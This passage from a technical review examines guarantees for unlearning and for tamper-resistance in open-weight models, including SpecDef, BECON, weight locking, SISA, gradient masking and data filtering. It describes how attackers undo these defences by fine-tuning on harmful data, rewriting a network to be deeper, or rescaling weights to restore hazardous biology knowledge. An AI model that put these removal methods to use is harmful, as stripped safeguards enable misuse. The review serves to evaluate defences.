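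Wider noise makes the certificate less informative about fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues used σ = 0.8 to certify moves of up to 1.0 in ResNet-18. Adding noise of that size to each of about 11 million weights puts the sampled networks about 2,650 from the released weights, so they do not directly measure accuracy within a distance of 1.0. Suppose the forgotten knowledge returns only within 0.1 of one particular point that lies 1.0 away. Gradient descent may lead straight to that point, but random noise will almost never land near it, so the certified accuracy can stay at the level of guessing. The theorem would apply to an attacker who added the same noise after fine-tuning, but no attacker has a reason to do that.

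Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on altered CIFAR-10 pictures and certified, with q = 0.9, that its accuracy on ordinary pictures would be at most 9.0 per cent if its weights moved by up to 1.0. But when they fine-tuned it on ordinary pictures, its accuracy rose to nearly 60 per cent within a distance of 2.0. They also fine-tuned a classifier that had trained in the usual way on pictures altered by their own method. Its accuracy rose from 11.6 to 72.4 per cent, mostly within a distance of 1.0.

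The attack's result was much closer to the certified figure for a classifier trained with noise in its weights. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy only from 10.7 to 13.0 per cent, compared with the certified 13.7. Fine-tuning on the test pictures themselves raised it to 15.3 per cent. Training with noise may make accuracy vary more smoothly across nearby weights, so that random samples represent them better, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

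Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat a low bound as a sign that a model has forgotten deeply. It could equally mean that the noise has ruined the network, since a ruined network also does no better than guessing. Measuring the noisy networks' accuracy on the retain set would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Transferring the bound to certified unlearning

Running the procedure on every unlearned model would be expensive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore propose to certify a single retrained model, w, and to transfer its bound to models produced by (ε, δ)-unlearning. Their proof uses a ball of radius η around w. If another retrained model falls in the ball with probability p, an unlearned model u does so with probability at least

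e^(−ε) × (p − δ)

When u is in the ball, they conclude that the bound for moves of up to η from w also holds for moves of up to η from u.

This uses the allowance η twice. The unlearned model may already be η away from w, and under the theorem someone can then move it by another η, so the total distance can reach 2η. The percentile should be Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + 2η/σ). For the median (q = 0.5) with η = σ, that is the 98th percentile instead of the 84th.

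The theorem fails as stated for a network with one weight whose accuracy rises steadily with that weight. Suppose w is 0, and η and σ are both 1. The supposed bound, the 84th percentile of accuracy among the noisy networks around w, is then the accuracy at a weight of 1. An unlearned model with a weight of 1 lies within the ball, and a further change of 1 takes its weight to 2. The median accuracy of the noisy networks around 2 is the accuracy at 2, which exceeds the bound.

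Doubling the distance in the formula corrects the theorem but halves its range. For q = 0.9 and η = σ, the correct percentile is the 99.95th, which 1,000 samples are too few to bound.

The probability p is a more serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 ten times on the same altered pictures and found that the difference between corresponding weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. They took this as evidence that noise of 0.25 per weight would cover other training runs. But over 11 million weights, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of about 33. If retrained models are typically that far apart, a ball of radius 1.0 around one of them will contain practically none of the others. p is then close to zero, which makes the transferred guarantee useless. Even if every retrained model fell inside the ball, the formula with ε = 1 would guarantee only a 37 per cent chance that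 the bound applies to an unlearned model.

The definition of certified unlearning also lets a result about retrained models carry over to unlearned models more directly, without using a ball. Let R be the set of all weights whose noise-test result is below a chosen limit. If 99 per cent of retrained models are in R, then with ε = 1 and a negligible δ, at least 97 per cent of unlearned models are in R too. The developer would have to test many retrained models instead of one. An unlearned model that passed could still relearn quickly, because the test uses random noise.

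## Proofs that retraining can be made slow, and their limit

An absolute guarantee limits how quickly anyone can train a model, regardless of what it still knows. Researchers call this goal training resistance, immunization or locking. They have proved theorems about curvature and the computation that training requires, but none sets a useful minimum for every attacker who has the weights of a real network.

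### Defences without proofs

The best-known early methods, RepNoise and TAR, were published in 2024 without such a guarantee. RepNoise pushes a model's representations of harmful text towards noise. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, aiming to find weights that make these attacks fail.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested both methods and their own, BECON, on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They attacked the protected models by fine-tuning them on harmful questions and answers, then used a moderation model to count the models' harmful responses.

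| Passes through the harmful data | TAR (% harmful) | RepNoise (% harmful) | BECON (% harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

RepNoise seemed to resist retraining for 20 passes but had failed by 100. It also failed at a higher learning rate, where its share of harmful outputs rose from 9.6 per cent at 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 54.5 per cent at 10⁻⁴.

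*A Few Steps Further* (2026) reports the same erosion in all 72 of its attacks on defended models. At the highest learning rate, six defended Llama 3.1 models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended model scored 0.528. Some attacks also damaged the model. One defended Qwen3 model lost almost half its score on ordinary tasks, so a more harmful model is not always more useful to the attacker.

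### How curvature limits the learning rate

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is

½u² + ½ × 10,000 × v²

The curvature is 1 along u and 10,000 along v. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by (1 − η) and v by (1 − 10,000η). If η is above 0.0002, each step moves v past zero and leaves it farther away than before, so training diverges. At η = 0.0001, v reaches zero in one step, but u shrinks by only 0.01 per cent per step and takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

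Training is slow here because the curvatures differ, and the steep direction requires a learning rate far too small for the shallow one. If both curvatures were 10,000, a rate of 0.0001 would bring both weights to zero in one step. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, 10,000 in this case, is called the condition number.

### Raising curvature without changing outputs

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues use this effect as a defence called SpecDef, which modifies a few layers once, before release. Each layer's weight matrix stretches some directions of its input more than others, and the stretch factors are called singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a number α and adds a layer that divides by α in the same directions, so the network's outputs stay the same.

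Suppose α is 1,000. Along an inflated direction, the added layer receives inputs 1,000 times as large, which makes the curvature for its weights about a million times as large. The learning rate then has to fall by a similar factor to keep training stable. Directions that SpecDef did not change keep their old slopes, so the weights barely move along them at the new rate.

The supporting theorem sets a minimum on the largest curvature. For a part of the network's curvature that factors into three matrices A, B and C, where B is the chosen weight matrix,

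largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two matrices, and the cosines measure how well the matrices' main directions line up. If the other factors stay fixed, inflating B by a factor of α raises this minimum by the same factor. If a cosine is zero, the minimum is zero. Rosati and colleagues therefore inflate 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, which gives more chances of a good alignment.

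They tested SpecDef on Llama 3.1 8B against two attacks. One retrained an ELM-unlearned version on hazardous biology, and the other trained the model to answer harmful requests. For a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the table gives the average number of steps until a model scored 60 per cent or collapsed, and its average final score.

| Inflation α | Biology: steps | Biology: final score (%) | Harmful requests: steps | Harmful requests: final score (%) |
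|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmodified) | 120 | 61.6 | 293 | 61.9 |
| 1,000 | 176 | 42.4 | 33 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 20.4 | 13 | 61.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 21.6 | 10 | 4.3 |

At an inflation of α = 1,000,000, every run in both attacks collapsed at all five learning rates tested. Smaller inflations could help the attacker. At α = 1,000, the model reached an average harmfulness of 67.4 per cent after 33 steps instead of 293, although at least one of the three runs collapsed. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up learning as long as the steps remain stable.

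SpecDef also blocked fine-tuning of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion weights, at α = 10,000. An attack that made the image generator Stable Diffusion produce nude images again, about 119 of them without the defence, yielded none in 205 attempts with it. Three optimizers that adapt to curvature failed to get around the defence when the inflation was large enough. Even at α = 1 billion, scores on four standard benchmarks of ordinary abilities changed by at most 1 percentage point.

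Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a successful defence, but the attacker still has the downloaded file and can start again with a lower learning rate. SpecDef relies on a practical limit on how low the rate can go, because many language models learn nothing at rates below about 10⁻⁶. That limit is an observation about particular models and optimizers, and the curvature theorem does not establish it.

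### Minimum and maximum training times

A certificate of slow recovery needs a theorem that every allowed attack takes at least some number of steps. Many convergence theorems prove the reverse, that one method takes at most some number. Rosati and colleagues give this formula for gradient descent:

steps = (L × distance)² / ε²

L is a limit on the curvature, the distance is measured from the released weights to the end point of training, and ε is the gradient length at which training counts as finished. The paper calls the formula a lower bound, but its proof shows only that this many steps are enough.

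For example, if a single weight w starts at 1 and the loss is 50w², the curvature is 100, and with ε = 1 the formula gives 10,000 steps. But one step at a learning rate of 0.01 brings the weight to zero, where the loss is lowest. The formula for Nesterov's accelerated method, a faster relative of gradient descent, also gives a number of steps that suffices.

Lower bounds in optimization theory show that every method that uses only gradients is slow on at least one smooth, bowl-shaped loss. This worst-case loss can be artificial, so the bounds do not prove that fine-tuning a particular released model will be slow.

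Nguyen and colleagues criticize an earlier defence for the same confusion. In 2025, Amber Zheng and colleagues proposed slowing harmful training by raising the condition number, and relied on a theorem that gives an upper bound on the remaining error. In the two-weight example, gradient descent finishes in one step if u is already zero, even though the condition number is 10,000.

#### Relearning convergence delay

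*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* measures resistance by adding up the excess loss at each step of relearning:

delay = sum over steps t of (loss on the forget set after t steps − lowest possible loss)

If the excess loss starts at 8 and halves at every step, the delay is 8 + 4 + 2 + …, or 16. A model that stays bad at the forgotten task for longer has a larger delay. The delay uses the whole recovery curve, so it depends less on the choice of target than a count of steps does.

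For gradient descent with a suitable learning rate on a convex loss, the paper proves that

0 ≤ delay ≤ condition number × initial excess loss

The right-hand side is an amount of retraining that is always enough for the attacker to succeed. The left-hand side is the minimum the attacker is guaranteed to need, which is zero. Unlearning that raises the condition number therefore raises the upper bound on the delay, but the actual delay need not change.

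A more general version assumes strong convexity, meaning that the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction at every setting of the weights. Such a loss has exactly one lowest point. The two-weight network a × b × x doesn't meet this condition. Its loss, ½(ab − 1)², is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at the point halfway between them. It also has a flat valley, because the loss is zero for every pair of weights with ab = 1. Networks with many layers have similar valleys whenever rescaling their weights leaves their outputs unchanged.

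Strong convexity does hold for some narrow attacks, such as training only a final linear layer with a penalty on large weights. But in those cases it helps the attacker, because it guarantees that gradient descent makes steady progress.

#### A lower bound for gradient descent

Nguyen and colleagues prove a real lower bound, also under strong convexity. For a condition number κ above 2 and most workable learning rates, it has the form

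excess loss after T steps ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^(3T) × initial excess loss − c × S

where c is slightly smaller than the learning rate and S is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the gradients along the way. The printed theorem leaves the first gradient out of S, and the inequality can then fail after a single step. It is correct with that gradient included.

Suppose the condition number κ is 1,000, the learning rate is 0.01 and the initial excess loss is 1. If every squared gradient length is 0.2, at least 95 per cent of the excess remains after ten steps. If every squared length is 20, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem sets no limit. The guarantee therefore requires gradients that stay small throughout the attack, as well as a high condition number. A developer would have to prove that the gradients stay small for all the weights the attack might reach.

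BECON trains a model towards both small gradients on harmful text and a high condition number. When it was added to NPO on Zephyr 7B, accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 26 per cent after three passes of relearning, but rose to 51 per cent with NPO alone. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because it covers only gradient descent on the full dataset with a strongly convex loss. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

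A simple bound on the number of training steps can cover every training method. If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, and no step moves the weights further than s, then lowering the loss by g takes at least g / (G × s) steps. With g = 2, G = 10 and s = 0.01, that is 20 steps. But the attacker chooses s, and larger steps lower the bound. Raising the curvature also tends to lower it by raising G.

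| Result | What it limits | Attacks covered | Minimum recovery time for a released network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDef's curvature theorem | Largest curvature, from below | None directly | No |
| Step formulas of Rosati and colleagues | Steps needed, from above | Gradient descent or Nesterov's method | No |
| Classical worst-case bounds | Steps needed, from below | All methods that use only gradients | No, only for some worst-case loss |
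| Relearning convergence delay | Total excess loss, from above | Gradient descent | No |
| Lower bound of Nguyen and colleagues | Remaining loss, from below | Gradient descent on the full dataset | Only if the loss is strongly convex and gradients stay small |

### What it costs to undo the defence

Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on their own approach. An attacker who understands the defence can rewrite the network as a deeper one in which the largest singular value is much smaller. If that value is M, a network k times as deep can bring it down to

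M^(1/k)

while computing the same outputs. The table shows the effect for M = 1,000,000.

| Depth, relative to the released network | Largest singular value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 |
| 4 | about 32 |

If the defender squares the inflation to 10¹², the attacker needs six times the depth instead of three to reach 100. Because the number of weights grows roughly in proportion to the depth, this millionfold increase in inflation only about doubles the number of weights the attacker needs.

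In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with one modified layer, this restored fine-tuning on hazardous biology, and the model again passed 60 per cent within 30 to 130 steps. Rosati and colleagues then modified all the layers of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights. Undoing an inflation of 100,000 took about four times as many weights, and undoing one of 10 million took about ten times as many. For the larger inflation, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attacker could do this with a single good consumer graphics card.

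These figures are upper bounds on the effort an attacker needs, and an easier attack may exist. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, argue that defences built from known output-preserving changes follow simple patterns, which an informed attacker can detect and reverse with negligible effort. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef does not hide its changes.

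It is less certain how far the limit applies beyond SpecDef. A further theorem shows that, if the data are bounded and the network's other components do not amplify signals much, only changes to the weight matrices can make curvature arbitrarily high. Rosati and colleagues conclude that any defence that works by slowing convergence is open to the same attack. But they dismiss the main alternatives with informal arguments and earlier research. For instance, trapping training in a bad local minimum seems impractical because such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape with random noise. Their theorem also does not cover defences that make each step need more computation instead of requiring more steps.

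### Guarantees for particular data or attackers

SpecDef slows training on all data, including harmless data. Users could no longer adapt the model to their own work, which is one of the main reasons to publish weights. A defence that slowed only harmful training would be more useful, but its proof would have to separate harmful data from all the other data an attacker might use.

Rosati and colleagues took up this problem in a later paper, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety* (2026). They describe their guarantees from this line of work as holding "under specified attack assumptions", which may not cover an attacker who uses another optimizer, for example.

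*Gradient Immunity* (2026) adds a layer that blocks the gradients from harmful examples, so that training on them has no effect. This protection depends on the layer blocking every harmful example, because the gradients from any that get through change the weights, and the protection can then fail. Continued training on harmless data did not destroy the separation between harmful and safe text, but this is an easier test than an attack designed to get past the layer.

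### Making each step more expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple replace certain blocks in a language model with networks of about 140 to 150 thin layers. The new blocks learn to imitate the old ones by distillation and have roughly as many weights, but they produce many more intermediate numbers. A network can discard most of these numbers as it produces an answer, but training normally has to keep them to calculate the gradient.

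Under their definition, a model is locked if, for every task and every target score, the most efficient attack on it takes at least κ times as much computation as the most efficient way of adapting the original model. Here κ is a multiplier, not a condition number. The attacker may know exactly how the lock works but has far less computing power than it would take to train or distil a comparable model from scratch.

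The proof covers much less than this definition. It shows that κ grows at least in proportion to d / r, where d is the width of the model's representations and r is the width of the thin layers. For a width of 1,024 and thin layers of width 32, d / r is 32, but the proof does not specify the constant that multiplies it. The proof also assumes that the attacker keeps every intermediate number in memory and that both models need the same amount of training text. Standard software can recompute the intermediate numbers instead of storing them, so the proof does not bound the attack that uses the fewest resources.

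Sakamoto and colleagues allowed this recomputation when they fine-tuned a locked 600-million-weight Qwen3 model on Wikipedia text. They compared the resources needed to reach the locked model's lowest loss across four learning rates.

| Measure of cost | Locked model compared with original |
|---|---|
| Training text | 4.8 times |
| Arithmetic, including recomputation | 6.4 times |
| Measured GPU time | 109 times |

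The figure of 109 comes from an implementation that also ran slowly when only producing text, and the paper says it overstates the slowdown for a better-equipped attacker. The paper calls 6.4 a floor, but that figure depends on the measured 4.8, which a better training recipe could lower. The original model also reached a loss that the locked model never did, so the measured ratio has no upper limit for some target losses.

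A ratio gives an absolute guarantee only if the original cost has a known minimum. If adapting the original model costs $50, a 6.4-fold increase raises that to $320, which would stop few determined attackers. Someone could also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. That takes about as much computing as the locking did, but once one person has done it, everyone else can use the result.

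Locking also reduced the model's quality. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent, and on a set of hard science questions from 33.7 to 29.0 per cent. Longer distillation narrowed the gap on ordinary text.

Sakamoto and colleagues chose to change the architecture partly because searching for weights that resist training seems self-defeating, since the defender has to find them by training and the attacker has the same tools. The researchers tried to increase curvature by gradient descent in a small network for handwritten digits while keeping its outputs fixed. They tested 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates, but no run reached the high-curvature settings that simple rescaling produces directly.

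### When slow training would be enough

Making retraining slow does not erase what a model has learned. SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so a model that explains how to grow a pathogen before the modification will still explain it afterwards. Slowing retraining also does not stop prompts that get around suppression, nor does it satisfy a request to delete someone's records.

Convergence-rate control could still be enough to prevent accidental damage to a model's safeguards. Customers who fine-tune a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards without meaning to, and they have no reason to undo a defence. Rosati and colleagues recommend the method for such cases but advise against relying on it where skilled attackers are likely.

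A company that sells fine-tuning as a service is in a stronger position, because it keeps the weights and chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps. Customers cannot switch to another training procedure, so a guarantee for just one is valuable. Nguyen and colleagues tested this setting with 1,000 training examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest mathematics problems. After fine-tuning, 23.9 per cent of an ordinarily trained Llama 2 model's responses to malicious prompts were harmful, compared with 3.7 per cent for BECON, which also solved more of the mathematics problems. For published weights, slow training would be enough only if it provably required more resources than attackers had, taking into account any preparation before training and their ability to share one unlocked copy.

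## Keeping knowledge out or apart during training

A developer who expects deletion requests, or who knows in advance which material is dangerous, can prepare before training. The developer can confine each document's influence to a part of the system that can later be retrained or deleted, or leave the dangerous material out of the training data. Neither approach requires erasing anything from weights that also hold the rest of the model's knowledge, and some versions come with an exact guarantee.

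### Separate models for separate data

In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed SISA training, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. With ten shards, it works as follows:

1. Split the training data at random into ten shards, so that each example is in exactly one.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, without exchanging weights or gradients between models.
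3. To classify something new, run all ten models and take a majority vote or average their probabilities.
4. To delete an example, retrain the one model whose shard contained it, and leave the other nine alone.

The nine untouched models never trained on the deleted example, so removing it doesn't change them. The tenth is retrained from random weights without the example. The ten models together then have exactly the same distribution as if the whole procedure had run without it. This is (ε, δ)-unlearning with ε = δ = 0, and the proof uses no property of neural networks. An attacker can't use fine-tuning to distinguish these models from ten that never had the example, unless the attacker also kept a copy of the old tenth model.

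The proof holds only if removing one example leaves the others in their shards and deletion requests don't depend on the trained models. If people asked for deletion only after seeing the system's output about them, their requests would carry information about the original models, nine of which stay in use. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) lists some later algorithms that also cover such adaptive requests.

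A single deletion costs about a tenth of full retraining. If the developer collects K requests and handles them together, they may fall in several shards. With N examples and S shards, the expected number of examples to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

The part in the outer brackets is the chance that at least one deletion falls in a given shard. For 100,000 examples and ten shards, the formula gives these costs:

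| Deletions handled together | Examples to retrain on, ten shards | Examples to retrain on, single model | Cost relative to single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,999 | 99,999 | 10 |
| 5 | 40,946 | 99,995 | 41 |
| 10 | 65,122 | 99,990 | 65 |
| 30 | 95,731 | 99,970 | 96 |

In their experiments too, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappeared once there were more than about three requests per shard.

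Slicing reduces the computation a little further. The developer divides each shard into R slices, adds them to the training data one at a time, and saves the weights before each addition. After a deletion, training restarts from the weights saved just before the example's slice was added. On average this takes 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the computation needed to retrain the whole shard, or 70 per cent with ten slices. The average never falls below two thirds, because the later stages train on the most data and most deletions affect them. With ten shards of ten slices each, one deletion takes about 7 per cent of the computation of full retraining.

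Each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make it less accurate. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on shopping records and on pictures of house numbers, and retraining was 4.63 and 2.45 times as fast, respectively. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 classes, retraining was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting from a network pretrained on public pictures reduced the loss. On CIFAR-100 with ten shards, ordinary accuracy then fell by about 4 points, but the guarantee did not cover the public pictures.

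SISA saves little computation when the unwanted material is spread across the data. Jha and colleagues found text from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in 147 documents. If those documents were split at random among ten shards, the chance of a given shard containing none of them would be 0.9¹⁴⁷, or about one in 5 million. The developer would have to retrain all ten models, which saves no computation over starting again. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the examples that people are most likely to withdraw, which helps when the developer can predict them. But the song's words also appear in a Python file and a restaurant review, which nobody would have grouped with song lyrics.

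Later methods use adapters, small sets of added weights that learn while a pretrained network stays fixed. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains successive adapter layers on a growing number of data slices. If someone withdraws an example from the fourth slice, the developer can switch off the layers trained on that slice and keep those trained only on the first three. The method also trains copies with the slices in different orders, so a deletion that disables most of one copy may leave another nearly intact. It assumes that deletion requests concern only the fine-tuning data, so a hospital could use it to remove a patient's records from an adapter but not pathogen instructions from the underlying language model.

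*Unlearning at Scale* instead records the random seeds and the order of the data, so that a developer can replay the original training without the deleted examples. The replay has to cover everything after the first deleted example, so it saves little computation if that example came early. But it gives an auditor a computation to repeat, which Thudi and colleagues argue is necessary to support a claim of deletion.

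### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Splitting the data ten ways also prevents a model from learning what the shards have in common. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a single network but controls which of its weights each passage can change. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and one attention head (a part that combines information from different positions in the text) in each block of the network for the unwanted subject. Training then depends on how a passage is labelled:

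- On a passage labelled as unwanted, only the reserved weights change.
- On a passage labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off and the others learn to manage without them.
- On an unlabelled passage, all the weights are active and all of them change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This procedure can work even when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled. Suppose a model's output on some fact is r + f, where r is an ordinary weight and f a reserved one, both starting at 0, and the correct output is 1. With the loss ½(r + f − 1)², the slope for each weight is r + f − 1. Labelled passages change only f, which rises to 1 while r stays at 0. If an unlabelled passage with the same fact comes later, the slope is already 0, so r does not change. Deleting f then removes the fact. If the unlabelled passage had come first, one step with learning rate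 0.1 would have raised both weights to 0.1, and r would have stayed at 0.1 after f was deleted.

Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage in a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the unwanted subject, and they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, which is 0.7 per cent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model could have learned from all of it. The proportion that leaked was smaller in larger models, but this model was the largest they tested. They measured leakage from the loss immediately after deletion, so the result does not include knowledge that the remaining weights might hold in suppressed form.

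A relearning test on another model addressed that possibility. The researchers trained networks with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared masking with RMU and with two filters. The weak filter removed articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

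| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

The model trained with the weak filter is the one that retraining without the labelled articles would produce, so masking met the relative standard in this test. Masking's slight advantage may come partly from the masked model being weaker overall, since masking needed about 5 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, its relearning curve eventually merged with the weak filter's.

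The evidence for gradient masking is experimental, and an exact proof like SISA's would not apply to it, because the ordinary weights depend on the unwanted text even if no unwanted passage ever changes them directly. In the example above, suppose that f is already 1 and an unlabelled, harmless passage also calls for an output of 1. The slope is 0, so r stays at 0, whereas in a filtered model r would have learned from the passage. A developer could prevent this by switching off the reserved weights for all other text, but then any unwanted passage that nobody labelled would train the ordinary weights in full, as it does when a filter misses it. The method tolerates missing labels because of the same shared training that rules out the proof. In the Spanish experiment, the unwanted text also changed some of the remaining weights directly, because the weights that represent individual tokens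 learned from both languages and were kept after deletion.

Other researchers have extended the idea to more subjects and larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each of several subjects a small removable module, so that a company can offer different users different abilities from one model. Letting a subject's text also change the core of the network makes the model better at that subject but makes the subject harder to separate out. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses models with up to 32 billion weights. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains only adapters, so deleting an adapter cannot remove anything the model learned in pretraining.

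#### A removable part for every article

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide the data much more finely. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each article's title determines a random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000 in each layer, and another 500 neurons are active for every article. A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's 100 neurons, because other articles interfere less with them. The 500 shared neurons mostly store information that many articles repeat.

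When the researchers replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost the facts that appeared nowhere else and kept the ones it could learn or infer from other articles. Its behavior closely matched that of a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the method withstood a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

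Switching neurons off doesn't change any weights, however, so it only suppresses what the model learned if the weights are public. Anyone with the model and an article's title can work out which neurons to switch back on. The developer can permanently set those neurons to zero instead, but different articles share neurons. Each deletion would zero 1.25 per cent of the pool, and 80 deletions would zero about 63 per cent of it. The 500 neurons shared by all articles have also trained on every article, and no theorem limits what they retain.

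#### Moving knowledge after pretraining

Moving knowledge into a removable part of an existing model would be more convenient. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attempts this with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The method adds new experts, trains them on the hazardous subject while discouraging the old ones from handling it, and then deletes them. The resulting model still answered 64.3 per cent of WMDP questions correctly, and 68.4 per cent when the researchers used gradient masking alone. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model had kept much of the knowledge. Masking can stop the original experts from learning more about a subject, but it does not remove what they have already learned. The method therefore ends with a cleanup step, which brings back the problem of telling suppression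 from erasure.

### Leaving the data out

The most direct approach is to remove unwanted documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons in models with 6.9 billion weights trained on 550 billion tokens. They used another language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The weak filter ran a classifier on the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it classified as harmless.

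In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98 per cent of the relevant ones, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation for training and barely affected general ability. The average over four general benchmarks was 55.5 per cent with the strong filter and 56.1 per cent without it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that scores on the usual WMDP biology questions overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other models could answer 405 of the questions from the options alone. With those 405 questions removed, the strong filter reduced accuracy from 43.0 to 35.4 per cent. When the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, accuracy fell from 36.3 to 24.4 per cent, about what guessing would score.

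They then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about dangerous biology, in two passes totalling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's representations of harmful text. The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores. An attack that combined fine-tuning with a relevant passage in the prompt defeated every defence they tried.

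O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. Their attack took 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while training the model took about 15,600. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But the papers came from PubMed, a public database, so this protection depends on how hard it is to select the right ones.

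Filtering may also work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested someone else's model that was trained without toxic and harmful text. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and examples in the prompt made it comply with harmful requests more easily. They suggest that precise facts, unlike a willingness to comply, come from a small number of documents.

### The re-examination of Deep Ignorance

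In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues questioned whether the missing data explained the filtered models' resistance. They rescaled attention weights, as they had in BERT-Tiny, to change how fast the models learn without changing their outputs. They used a factor of 8 to speed up the strongly filtered model and a factor of 1/24 to slow down the unfiltered one. Then they fine-tuned all the weights for 293 steps on WMDP biology questions, holding out 100. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians.

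| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Steps to first reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled by 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled by 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. Rescaling removed this difference on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model slower than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had trained on all the hazardous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance is an artefact of the form in which the weights were released, and that filtering may provide little or no resistance once an attacker can change that form. They limit this conclusion to these runs and this amount of fine-tuning.

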